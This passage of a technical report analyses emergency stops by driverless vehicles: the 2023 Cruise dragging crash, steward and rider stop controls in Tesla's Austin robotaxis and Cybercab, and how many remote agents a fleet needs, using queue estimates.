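The ADS may not know whether anybody is under the vehicle. On the figures above, even a one in 500 chance that somebody is there would rule out driving to the kerb. After the vehicle hits something that the ADS can no longer locate, the chance is probably much higher, so the vehicle should stay still until somebody has checked underneath.

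### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 pm, a driverless Cruise car crossed Market Street in San Francisco in the right-hand lane, next to a Nissan with a human driver. A woman crossing the far side of the junction against the signal had passed in front of the Cruise car and paused in the Nissan's lane.

The sequence comes from the engineering consultancy Exponent, whose analysis Cruise published along with an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The times are in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit the woman.

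| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, with the car 6.6 m from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise ADS begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | By now its left front wheel has run over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
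| 5.8 | A mismatch in the wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian. It would have had to start braking by the moment she landed, and a human driver would probably have hit her too. But an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

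The car drove on because the ADS got the position of the impact wrong. Just before the collision, its laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The collision system therefore registered an impact on the side of the car, although she was in front of it. Cruise's software treated this as less severe than a frontal collision, so it chose an "outermost lane stop", a type of pull-over, instead of an emergency stop.

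The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the ADS did not accept the position as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite misjudging the impact. The software's failure to recognise the woman as a pedestrian did not affect this choice, because after a collision it treated every object other than a vehicle the same way.

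No remote agent could have prevented the second movement. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, and the dragging ended seven seconds later. In that time an agent would have had to open the video, realise that she was underneath and send a stop. Her feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras throughout, so an agent would have had a good chance of seeing them if the car had waited.

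### What Cruise's staff knew

Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona received the first report of the crash. A Cruise employee interviewed the centre's staff on 10 and 12 October. According to the employee's notes, one agent saw the "ped flung onto hood of AV" and heard the bumps, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not interview either agent, so it is unclear whether they realised that the woman was under the car as it moved.

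According to notes from a Cruise meeting on 3 October, remote assistance had characterised the crash as a "minor collision", for which the design allowed a pull-over. Exponent says the automated driving system (ADS) chose to pull over. Exponent's account fits the timing better, since the car moved off less than two seconds after the impact.

Cruise had data revealing the dragging long before most of its staff knew about it. Within seconds of the collision, the car produced a computerised recording of its movements, which a member of the remote assistance team viewed. A Cruise director used data from the Arizona centre to work out that the car had probably moved with the woman underneath, but he did not tell colleagues until 3:45 am, more than six hours after the crash. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 am, but the system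 sent no notification until 6:28 am, when it had processed the rest of the car's data.

More than 100 Cruise employees had been informed of the dragging before the company met regulators later on 3 October. NHTSA had asked in advance whether the automated driving system or a remote assistant could tell that a pedestrian was trapped. Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full video at the meetings, several of which had connection problems, but did not point out the dragging. Cruise's press office went on telling journalists that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact.

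That afternoon, engineers and safety staff asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a software fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify grounding it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The sequence was unusual, but every car with that software had the same rule to pull over after a supposed side impact.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying in its order that the pull-over had "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury to a pedestrian". Cruise never regained the permit, which the California State Assembly describes as "revoked".

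Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof that Cruise had set out to mislead them. That conclusion deserves some caution because the firm did not interview the regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Exponent's account of the car's movements is more dependable because, although Exponent relied on data from Cruise, it could compare footage from several cameras with the records of speed, steering and braking.

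### When stopping causes the problem

Cruise's car should have stayed where it was, but stationary vehicles also cause harm. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have concentrated on avoiding collisions and neglected how a stopped vehicle affects the street around it.

In one of 11 incidents collected from news reports, a legislative hearing and city documents, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not move. In another, several vehicles in Austin pulled over during severe weather but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Pulling over usually ranks above stopping in the lane, but it still went wrong in Austin because the vehicles stopped in poor places.

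The list supports the general point, but it is a weaker collection than its length suggests. Five of the 11 entries come from the same hearing. One concerns a food delivery robot that blocked a fire engine. Four are not mainly about stopping in a bad place:

- a car that police pulled over for driving without headlights, and which then moved forward;
- vehicles that drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires;
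- a vehicle that drove away from police officers;
- the Cruise crash.

Exponent's timeline of the Cruise crash shows that the dragging began when the car moved again after stopping. Tandon and colleagues misread the crash when they write that the car came to a sudden stop, "which in the end caused more harm". The case is evidence for keeping a car stopped longer after a collision and checking underneath it before it moves again.

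One proposal is for vehicles to take more information from people. A vehicle would recognise a police officer's gestures, follow spoken instructions such as "pull over at the curb", and use public data on lane closures. Remote staff would help when this was not enough. Before obeying an instruction, the vehicle would estimate how likely it was that it had understood the instruction and that the person had the authority to give it, and would check that the action was safe.

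A vehicle that can follow hand gestures might avoid some bad stops, especially where a person on the street can see a better place to stop. In one cited study, software recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds. However, the researchers tested it under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures. Smoke, rain or a partly hidden officer could make recognition much harder. Even at that accuracy, a vehicle would misread about three gestures in 100, and one of those might be an order to stay still.

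Recognising gestures would also do little to help a vehicle that can no longer drive. For the North Beach cars, the paper instead recommends better failure controls that would get a vehicle to a safe place before it stops. This recommendation is closer to California's requirement for a controlled stop than to the paper's main proposal.

The paper does not test its proposal or estimate how often stopping causes harm. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. A list of bad stops cannot show how many other stops prevented a crash. California's immobilization reports should help because they will record how long each vehicle blocked a lane, whether it stopped on rail tracks and whether others from the same company stopped at the same time.

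### A decision table for difficult places

The table lists suggested defaults that an operator would have to test on its own roads. They apply whether the order to stop comes from the ADS, an agent or someone aboard. Before using any row that involves moving the vehicle, the ADS or the person giving the order needs to confirm that nobody is underneath it or directly in its path.

Some situations fall under two rows of the table. A car that catches fire in a tunnel should drive out if the exit is close and the fire is small, because smoke from a stationary car could trap everyone behind it. If a person may be trapped under a car on rail tracks, the operations centre should ask the railway to stop trains immediately and leave any movement of the car to rescuers at the scene.

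| Situation | If the vehicle can still drive | If it cannot | What the operations centre should do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person may be underneath | Stay still with the parking brake on | Stay still | Call emergency services and block any restart |
| Junction | Continue to the far side, then pull over | Stop with hazard lights on, steering out of the crossing traffic if possible | Warn the police if the vehicle blocks traffic, and send a crew |
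| Rail tracks | Move clear in whichever direction is open | Unlock the doors and tell riders to get well away from the tracks | Call the railway's emergency number before anyone else |
| Tunnel | Drive out, then stop | Stop at the edge or in a lay-by, near an emergency exit if possible | Alert the tunnel operator and keep other vehicles in the fleet out |
| Fire or smoke in the vehicle | Stop at the first place where riders can get out safely, away from buildings and other vehicles | Stop at once and unlock the doors | Tell riders to leave and move away, then call the fire brigade |
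| Threat from someone outside | Keep the doors locked and leave by a clear route, without driving at anyone | Keep the doors locked unless staying inside is more dangerous | Speak to the riders and call the police |

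## Emergency and comfort stops ordered from inside the vehicle

A steward and a rider may both be able to reach the same stop button, but they use it for different reasons. The steward watches the driving and presses the button if the automated driving system (ADS) is about to make a mistake. The rider may be reading or asleep, and will usually want to stop for a reason unrelated to the driving, such as feeling sick.

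### What a steward should watch

A steward can brake but not steer, so they have to spot trouble early enough for braking to work. The most useful habit is to compare what the car is about to do with what the road allows. If the car is turning towards a gap at the kerb while a truck backs into it, the steward may have only a second or two to act.

The steward also needs to know what is behind the car, since an in-lane stop can cause a rear-end crash. The steward has no time to look back once a hazard appears, so they should check every few seconds and after each lane change. The interior mirror is angled for the driver's seat, so the car needs a second mirror, like a driving instructor's.

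In November 2019 the AVSC issued guidance on choosing, training and supervising the *in-vehicle fallback test driver*, the person aboard who is responsible for safety during tests of a Level 4 or 5 vehicle. Argo AI, a developer that closed in 2022, ran a four-week training programme that the certification body TÜV SÜD judged to comply with the guidance. A steward in a vehicle without a steering wheel needs extra practice in deciding whether a stop would make matters worse, because stopping the vehicle is their only way to intervene.

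Stewards on Dutch automated shuttles stand by to press a button, but they also approve the shuttle's moves at intersections. The shuttle waits until the steward has checked the traffic and approved the next move, according to Omanakuttannair, in *Study on the Importance of Stewards in Shared Autonomous Vehicles*, a student project at Delft University of Technology. A distracted steward therefore delays the shuttle, whereas the same lapse could cause a crash in a car that keeps going unless the steward objects. Requiring approval suits a shuttle that runs at 15 to 25 km/h past a few known junctions, but it would make a city taxi far too slow.

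The stewards who answered the project's questionnaire reported frequent emergencies and wanted more training in handling them. The project dates from about 2020, and stewards have a stake in being seen as necessary, so their reports of emergencies are weak evidence on whether today's shuttles need stewards. Their request for training is more persuasive, because they know which situations they felt unprepared for.

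### When to stop the car and when to leave it alone

The defaults in this table are suggestions that an operator would have to test. They do not come from any company's manual.

| What the steward notices | Order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The car is heading for a person, vehicle or barrier and has not slowed | In-lane stop | Braking is the only help the steward can give |
| The car is about to enter a closed road or an emergency scene | In-lane stop, before it enters | Moving on will make it harder to get out |
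| The car is already on rail tracks, halfway across a junction or in an oncoming lane, and is moving clear | None | Stopping there is worse than continuing |
| The car is already braking hard | None, unless it releases the brakes too soon | A second order adds nothing |
| The car is slow, hesitant or in the wrong lane for its turn | None, but report it | The trip will take longer, but nobody is in danger |
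| A warning light, an odd noise, or a rider who feels sick or wants to get out | Pull-over | There is time to find a good place |

The steward will sometimes be unsure whether the car is in danger. On a 25 mph street with nobody close behind, they should stop the car anyway, because a needless stop delays the trip by only a few seconds. On a fast road, they need to be more certain of the danger before stopping the car in its lane.

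After ordering a stop, the steward should first speak to the riders, who may otherwise open a door into traffic. "We're stopping, please stay in your seats" is enough. The steward should then call the operations centre and explain that a person ordered the stop. Otherwise an agent may assume that the car stopped because its software couldn't work out how to proceed, and clear it to go. If someone is hurt, the steward should phone the emergency services directly, because the steward can describe the injury and answer questions about it.

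The car should stay put until the steward and the centre both agree to restart it. The steward then notes the time, what they saw and what they expected the car to do, because the car's log records the button press but not the reason for it.

### From noticing a hazard to standing still

A car travelling at 30 mph covers 20 m in the 1.5 seconds a steward might take to notice a hazard, decide what to do and press the button. Firm braking, at 6 metres per second squared, adds 15 m, for a total of 35 m. If the button triggers a gentler stop, at 2.5 metres per second squared, braking adds 36 m, for a total of 56 m.

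| Speed | Travelled in 1.5 seconds | Total with firm braking | Total with gentle braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 mph (a slow shuttle) | 7.5 m | 10 m | 13 m |
| 30 mph | 20 m | 35 m | 56 m |
| 45 mph | 30 m | 64 m | 111 m |
| 65 mph | 44 m | 114 m | 212 m |

If a truck backs out 45 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph, firm braking stops the car 10 m short of the truck. With gentle braking, the car is still travelling at about 17 mph when it reaches the truck. The steward therefore has to know how hard the car will brake, and should feel it on a test track before carrying passengers.

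Keeping a thumb on the button might cut the time to one second, which shortens the stop by 7 m at 30 mph. Braking harder shortens it by 21 m but makes a crash from behind more likely and can throw riders forward. A reasonable compromise is to have the in-lane stop brake firmly and to tell stewards to use the pull-over for everything that can wait.

These distances apply if the ADS does nothing until the steward presses the button. The ADS will often have begun to brake already, and the steward's order will then make little difference. The steward matters most when the ADS has missed the hazard completely.

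### Tesla's first weeks in Austin

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025, with a steward in the front passenger seat of each Model Y. Notebookcheck's *Tesla robotaxi interface leaks on Model Y as Texas demands launch delay* describes a developer's screen, photographed before the launch, with two giant buttons marked "Pull Over" and "Emergency Stop". In the cars that carried passengers, riders could choose to pull over, stop in lane or call support, according to Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas*.

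"Stop in lane" is the better label. It tells the person pressing the button where the car will end up.

Nearly 60 hours into Tesla's Robotaxi service, a steward pressed "Stop in Lane" when a UPS truck ahead began to parallel park. The passenger, the investor and YouTuber Dave Lee, was close to his destination. Teslarati's *Watch the first true Tesla Robotaxi intervention by safety monitor* notes that the Tesla's steering wheel seemed to be turning sharply towards the same space. If so, "Pull Over" would have been the wrong button, because it could have sent the car towards the kerb where the truck was parking.

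The video cannot show whether the Tesla would have stopped by itself. Tesla could find out by replaying the car's sensor data through its software without the button press. Operators should do this after every steward intervention, because a stop that prevented a collision looks the same from the passenger seat as one that interrupted a normal manoeuvre.

### What a stop button cannot do

Other launch videos show errors that a stop would not have corrected. In one, the car carrying Tesla investor Rob Maurer hesitated at an intersection, entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic and crossed a double yellow line to reach a turn lane. Stopping would have left it facing the oncoming cars, while a driver could have steered it back.

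In another video, filmed by the author Ed Niedermeyer, a car braked hard after passing police vehicles that were not in its path. Its steward had no accelerator to override the braking. *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla’s Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) includes both videos and reports that NHTSA contacted Tesla the day after the launch. NHTSA had not opened an investigation at that point.

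A steward also cannot get a stationary car moving from the passenger seat. During a test ride by Ark Invest, a fund that holds Tesla shares, the car could not complete a left turn, so the steward got out, walked round to the driver's seat and drove. Electrek's *Awkward Tesla Robotaxi incident proves they are putting optics over safety* describes this as happening in the middle of traffic, but Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* reports that traffic was light. Ark edited the video, so viewers cannot tell how long the steward was on the road.

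Light traffic made the walk less risky, but a procedure has to work in heavy traffic too. Before getting out, the steward should have the operations centre confirm that the ADS will not move off. The steward should then switch on the hazard lights and wait for a gap in traffic, or stay in the car and wait for help if there is no safe gap. Tesla's remote staff can also drive a car slowly in rare cases, which may be safer than sending a steward out on foot.

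Steering can also avoid an obstacle in less distance than braking, and this advantage grows with speed. A car that accelerates sideways at 3 m/s² takes about 0.8 seconds to move 1 m sideways, and in that time it travels 11 m at 30 mph or 24 m at 65 mph. Firm braking to a stop takes 15 m at 30 mph and 70 m at 65 mph. The swerving distances do not include straightening up afterwards, and swerving is useless if the next lane is full. But a person who can only brake is at a much greater disadvantage on a freeway than on a city street.

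### The move to the driver's seat

On 1 September 2025 Tesla extended its Austin service to freeways and moved the stewards to the driver's seat as safety drivers. The distances above are reason enough for the move, but Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* suggests that the law may have mattered more, because Texas Senate Bill 2807 took effect the same day.

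The new law requires a company running driverless cars to show, among other things, that the cars can reach a minimal risk condition after a failure. Electrek argues that putting a supervisor in the driver's seat makes the service a supervised SAE Level 2 system, which lets Tesla avoid proving that it meets Level 4.

That argument is partly wrong, because Level 4 vehicles can have human oversight, which Electrek says is impossible. The AVSC wrote its guidance on test drivers specifically for Level 4 and 5 vehicles with a person aboard who oversees safety. The level depends on what the engineers designed the system to do without help, and somebody can still sit at the wheel during trials. However, a company could choose to describe its cars as Level 2 while a driver is present.

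Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* gives Electrek some support, because it tells emergency crews that nobody will be in the driver's seat when a car is in "Autonomous Mode". Taken literally, this means the freeway rides are not in that mode. The new roads and the new law arrived on the same date, so the timing alone cannot show whether one or both prompted the change.

### Was the passenger seat for show?

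Electrek says Tesla put a supervisor in the passenger seat, rather than the free driver's seat, only for appearance. This is plausible because Tesla's first guests were mostly invited investors, analysts and influencers, many of whom filmed their rides, and an empty driver's seat looks impressive on video. But there are other reasons for using the passenger seat.

A person with a steering wheel tends to take over early, so the developer does not see how the automated driving system (ADS) would have handled the rest of the situation. A person in the passenger seat can end the test but not change the vehicle's path. Some vehicles have no steering wheel. On one such shuttle, in the Dutch village of Appelscha, the steward could drive only with a joystick.

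Cruise gave a different reason for the minder in the front seat of its San Francisco test cars. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company kept people involved partly to "build trust with the public" (BusinessLIVE, 2021). In the Austrian Digibus trial, passengers said they felt safe because an operator was on board. However, a minder could also reassure riders from the driver's seat, and might well make them feel safer there.

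The case for moving the safety driver to the passenger seat therefore depends on how often the ADS needs an intervention other than a stop. A company can check this before moving anyone by sorting its safety drivers' past interventions. If they intervened 40 times over a given distance and needed only the brake in 38 cases, a steward, who can only stop the vehicle, could not have handled the other two. The company then has to judge how bad the outcome would have been in those two cases.

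Maurer's car needed steering and Ark's needed someone to drive it, which suggests that Tesla moved the steward to the passenger seat early. Neither ride ended in a crash, but a handful of videos is too few to estimate a crash rate. Jalopnik, which is critical of the launch, accepts that a car with a steward in the passenger seat is safer than one with nobody aboard. It is still less safe than a car with an attentive driver, who can brake as quickly as the steward can press a button and can also steer.

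### Empty cars and following cars

In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced rides in Austin "with no safety monitor in the car". Tesla's official account called them "full unsupervised", according to SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised*. But a rider's video showed other cars accompanying the robotaxi (Hurd, 2026, *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*).

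Hurd describes the cars following the robotaxi as full of safety monitors. The rider, Joe Tegtmeyer, was less sure and said of one of them, "I think they're using that for validation". Nobody had officially confirmed that car's purpose, according to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*. It is therefore not known whether anyone in a following car could stop the robotaxi or only watch it.

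A person in a car following the robotaxi would be a poor substitute for a steward inside it. At 30 mph, a car two seconds behind is 27 m back, and the robotaxi blocks part of the view ahead. Any order to stop would also have to go over a wireless link. The following car is more useful after a stop, because its crew can reach the riders in seconds, shield them from traffic and drive the robotaxi away.

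An escort car behind the robotaxi also keeps other drivers from following too closely, so a sudden stop is less likely to end in a crash. Results from escorted trial rides are therefore weak evidence of how often rear-end collisions would happen without an escort.

Hurd attributes Tesla's growing confidence to a change in its driving software. In the version sold to owners, the software now keeps trying to recover from errors that once led to an immediate handover. That is useful in a car with nobody to hand over to. But fewer handovers don't prove that the software makes fewer errors, because it may now recover from errors that it would once have handed over.

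By August the Austin fleet appeared to be running without stewards in the cars (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In September Tesla launched the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody can take over as the steward did on the Ark ride. Riders have found a hidden joystick on its touchscreen, but those who posted videos could not move the car with it (Jalopnik, *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*).

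### Crashes under supervision

Tesla's reports to NHTSA cover some crashes from the supervised period, including the two in Austin in which a steward asked for help and a remote employee then drove the car into something. According to Engadget, Tesla robotaxis in other crashes clipped the mirrors of two vehicles and hit, but did not kill, a dog that ran into the street.

A steward would have struggled to prevent these incidents. A driver can steer a few centimetres away from another vehicle's mirror, but a steward has to stop the car before the mirrors touch. The dog may have appeared too late for anyone to avoid it.

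As with remote driving, crash reports leave out successful interventions, so they cannot show how much the stewards helped. To measure the benefit, Tesla would have to publish how often stewards pressed the button, how far the cars drove, and how many presses were necessary, judged by replaying the sensor data. It would also have to report these figures separately for the two steward seats, because a crash rate that combines city and freeway rides cannot show which seating arrangement worked better.

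A person who has all the controls may still not use them in time. Motorhead counts 950 crashes with airbag deployment from January to September 2026 among Teslas using driver assistance, which the driver is supposed to supervise. Most of those drivers were ordinary owners without a steward's training, and other motorists may have caused some of the crashes. Comparing this total with the robotaxi service's record would require knowing how far the vehicles in each group drove.

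Crashes involving the Cybercab also can't settle whether removing the steward was safe. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, says the model was in eight crashes in its first two months of service. Without the distance driven and the cause of each crash, nobody can tell whether a person aboard would have reduced that number.

### Riders are not supervisors

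When the steward leaves, only the riders can order a stop from inside, but an operator should not expect them to replace the steward. Edward Straub, then executive director of the AVSC, compares them to people in a lift, who can press stop or call for help but are not responsible for supervising it. In WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), he writes that riders may need to interrupt a trip for emergencies "completely unrelated" to how well the ADS drives.

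The guidance that AVSC (2020) published that summer defines two controls:

- A *passenger-initiated emergency stop* sends a command that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop. Staff may restart the vehicle afterwards.
- A *passenger-initiated emergency call* connects the rider to staff, who can then reroute the vehicle or have it pull over.

The AVSC wants every driverless vehicle in a managed fleet to have one or both. It also wants them to be noticeably different from the controls for ordinary changes, such as stopping to collect a friend, which an operator might call a comfort stop rather than an emergency stop.

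*Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), published a year earlier by another industry group, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, recommends that every driverless taxi have a stop control that is always available and reasonably accessible. This is stricter than the AVSC's wording, which a taxi with only a call button would satisfy.

A call button lets a trained person talk a frightened rider out of stopping on a freeway, but it requires a working connection and an available staff member. A rider who sees flames should not have to wait in a queue, so a taxi also needs a stop control.

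The 2019 paper also says that the vehicle should first look for an immediately available place to stop outside the traffic lanes. If there is none, it should come to a controlled stop in its path and stay there until somebody such as the fleet operator authorises it to move. It may switch on its hazard lights. It should be able to stay still even if it loses power, and it could warn riders about vehicles passing close by.

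A patent listed on USPTO.report describes a similar sequence, in which the vehicle stops in its lane only if there is no parking place and the rider's request is an emergency. It also describes asking the rider whether they want to continue the trip, which would suit someone who only needs five minutes of fresh air. A patent does not show that any company uses the method.

### The controls in a Cybercab and a MOIA shuttle

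The descriptions of the Cybercab's controls come from Tesla's *Rider Guide* (2026), dated 4 September. MOIA's test rides still have safety drivers aboard.

| Control | What it triggers | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercab: "Pull Over" on the touchscreen or in the app | A stop at the side of the road as soon as it is safe | Tesla's support staff may call the rider |
| Cybercab: Stop button between the ceiling lights | A pull-over that ends the ride | The button connects the rider to support |
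| Cybercab: door lever pulled fully upwards | A stop in the lane, or possibly a pull-over at high speed | Tesla's support staff may call the rider |
| MOIA: support button above the seat | A call | Staff in the control centre |
| MOIA: red SOS/Stop button | An immediate call | Staff in the control centre, with help from the safety driver |

Waymo gives its riders a pull-over control on the cabin screen and in its app, and a separate way to call support.

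The most obvious button in the Cybercab is marked "STOP", but it makes the car pull over rather than stop where it is. Tesla has reason to choose this, since a rider who panics on a freeway will end up at the roadside instead of stopped in traffic. A label such as "Emergency pull-over" would tell the rider what to expect.

Tesla's instructions also conflict. The overview reserves the Stop button for emergencies, but the section on ending a ride lists it among the ways to pull over when "the situation is not immediately dangerous". The same section warns riders not to use any of these methods unless there is immediate danger. A rider who feels sick could read the instructions and still not know which control to use.

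The lever is a more serious concern because pulling it fully upwards mechanically releases the door as well as making the car stop in its lane. Gentle braking from 30 mph takes more than five seconds, and the door may be open throughout. Tesla warns riders not to get out before the car has stopped unless the danger is imminent. A separate control would let riders order an in-lane stop without opening a door. Tesla would still need to keep the lever, which opens the door when the car has no power.

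Tesla also tells riders to use the lever if the car does not stop after they ask it to pull over. It cautions that pulling over may take longer on a highway. At 65 mph, a car needs nearly a minute to reach an exit a mile away, and an anxious rider may think the button has failed. The screen and loudspeakers should therefore confirm the request at once and count down to the stop. The 2019 paper recommends immediate feedback for the same reason, by voice or by letting the rider feel the car slow down.

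Once a Cybercab has parked at the end of a trip, the rider opens the door by touching the screen or lifting the lever lightly. If the car detects an obstruction, the door stays shut until the rider holds down the icon. After an early stop, staff should help the rider choose the side away from traffic before the rider opens a door.

MOIA tells riders that its red button connects them to the control centre, but does not say whether the vehicle will stop in its lane or pull over. This matters little while a safety driver is aboard, but riders will need to know before MOIA removes the driver.

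### Accidental presses and false alarms

The 2019 paper distinguishes *misuse*, when a rider does not understand a control, from *abuse*, when a rider deliberately defeats its purpose. MOIA says it may exclude people from its test rides for misusing the red button. The threat may discourage pranks, but it will not prevent a bag strap from catching on a button. It may also make a nervous rider hesitate in a real emergency.

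Physical design works better against accidental presses. A recessed button is hard to press with an elbow, and a control that requires two movements is hard to trigger by chance. The easier a control is to trigger, the milder its effect should be. If one ride in 10,000 includes an accidental press, a fleet that provides 100,000 rides a day will make ten unplanned stops. Ten pull-overs would be a nuisance, but ten stops in live lanes could cause a crash. Tesla's design follows this principle, with an easily reached button that makes the car pull over and a stiff lever that stops it in its lane.

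It is less clear whether riders should be able to cancel a stop, and the 2019 paper leaves the question for further research. Letting a rider cancel a pull-over before the car changes lanes seems harmless unless one passenger has pressed the button to escape another, because the attacker could then cancel the request. It is safer for staff to speak to everyone in the car, look at the cabin video and decide whether to cancel the stop.

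### Illness and disabled riders

The operations centre cannot tell from a button press whether a rider feels sick and needs a comfort stop or has chest pain and needs an ambulance. The car should begin to pull over while an agent asks, because stopping at the kerb can do little harm and gives an ambulance a fixed place to go. In an emergency, Tesla asks riders to phone 911 before they contact its support staff. A rider who is too ill to speak cannot do either and will depend on the cabin checks for unresponsive riders.

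In a study commissioned by the British government, 91 people, ten of them children, rode in a virtual driverless taxi (Department for Transport, *User requirements to enable passengers of automated passenger services (APS) to perform*, 2025). Each participant experienced three of six emergencies, including a passenger they did not know falling ill, a fire with doors that would not open, and a stranger trying to open the door at a red light.

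The researchers recruited people with physical, hearing and vision impairments, and neurodivergent people, and asked what they would need to do and what would help them. The scenes lasted only 10 to 15 seconds and nobody was in danger, so the study cannot predict how people would behave in a real fire. It is more useful for identifying tasks a taxi driver normally does for riders, such as noticing the danger, explaining it and helping a wheelchair user get out.

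In the Cybercab, many of those tasks require physical abilities that some riders lack. Some riders cannot reach the Stop button on the ceiling. The touchscreen is of little use to a blind rider without speech output, and the lever needs a firm upward pull. A deaf rider cannot use a voice call. Measures against accidental presses can add to the difficulty, because a control that requires two movements may be too hard for someone with a tremor or the use of only one hand.

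An operator can reduce these problems by letting riders request a stop with a button within reach of each seat, a spoken command, or an app that works with a screen reader. Text on the screen should accompany every call. Helping riders get out is harder. The Cybercab's boot can hold a small folded wheelchair, but a rider who cannot walk to the back of the car cannot fetch it. If there is smoke, operations centre staff need to know from the booking that this rider will need help, and to tell the fire brigade immediately.

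### Threats from outside

Stopping can be the worst response when the danger is another person. If a stranger pulls at the door at a red light, a frightened rider may press the stop button because it is the most prominent, and the car will then pull over beside the attacker. A call to remote staff is more useful, because they can see who is outside, keep the doors locked and have the car leave when the road is clear.

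The operator can prepare for this by giving riders an alternative to stopping, such as a button marked "I feel unsafe" that locks the doors and starts a call. If the rider has already pressed stop, staff should be able to cancel the stop after speaking to the rider. The outside door button must also stay inactive until the rider or staff agree to open the door. Firefighters will still need a way in, so the car's emergency release has to work for them without being obvious to an attacker.

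## Staffing the fleet and handling many stopped vehicles at once

Remote help works only if an agent is free to give it. Agents are usually available on an ordinary day, but a power cut or a network fault can leave hundreds of vehicles needing help within minutes.

### Forty-three vehicles per agent

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or 43 vehicles per agent. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* misreports this as the total number of agents Waymo employs. Keeping 70 agents on duty day and night takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 300 people working 40 hours each.

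The ratio also counts vehicles that are charging or in a workshop. Waymo's cars were driving a little over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, about 1,600 cars were moving at any moment, or 23 per agent. But the 70 agents include specialists who handle collisions. If ten agents were busy with crashes, the other 60 would have had about 27 moving cars each.

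The ratio of vehicles to agents doesn't show how often the cars request help or how long each answer takes, which matter more. The average number of busy agents is the fleet's requests per hour multiplied by the minutes each one takes, divided by 60. If 3,000 vehicles each request help once an hour and an answer takes ten seconds, about eight agents are busy on average. If each vehicle requests help six times an hour and an answer takes two minutes, the average is 600. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars request help or how long answers take.

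The fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by November, so the February ratio is out of date. At a hearing in San Francisco on 2 March, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. Waymo had already published its worldwide numbers two weeks earlier.

### Ratios in China

Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, out of concern for traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs, according to a newsletter quoted by Human Progress. They have since relaxed the rule. Pony.ai told investors in early 2025 that it had one operator for every 20 vehicles and aimed for one for every 30 by the end of that year.

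The newsletter concludes that Waymo is well ahead, and that its ratio of vehicles to agents shows the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. This comparison is weak because it puts a legal minimum and a claim from an earnings call alongside a Waymo figure that includes parked cars. The agents' jobs may also differ between companies, since Waymo's agents work as a shared pool and do not watch particular vehicles. A high ratio may even mean that vehicles wait longer for help, because a company could double its ratio by halving its number of agents.

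### An invented queue

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 70 agents. Suppose 2,000 vehicles are on the road, each sends one help request an hour, and each request takes an agent one minute to answer. That is 2,000 minutes of work an hour, which keeps 33 of the 70 agents busy on average.

Call centres estimate waiting with the *Erlang C* formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators. If *N* is the number of agents on duty and *A* is the average number who are busy, the chance that a request has to wait is

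*P* = *X* / (*S* + *X*),

where *X* = (*A*^*N* / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *A*), and *S* is the sum of *A*^*i* / *i*! for every *i* from 0 to *N* − 1.

With 40 agents, about one request in five has to wait, usually for a few seconds. With 50 agents, about one in 200 has to wait, and with 70, almost none do. A manager who looked only at ordinary days could cut the staff from 70 to 50 and hardly notice the difference.

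If requests triple to 6,000 an hour, the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour, because 70 agents can answer only 4,200. After one hour, a new request waits about 26 minutes. If requests then fall back to the usual 2,000 an hour, the agents need another 49 minutes to clear the backlog. The formula does not apply during the surge, because it assumes that the staff can keep up on average.

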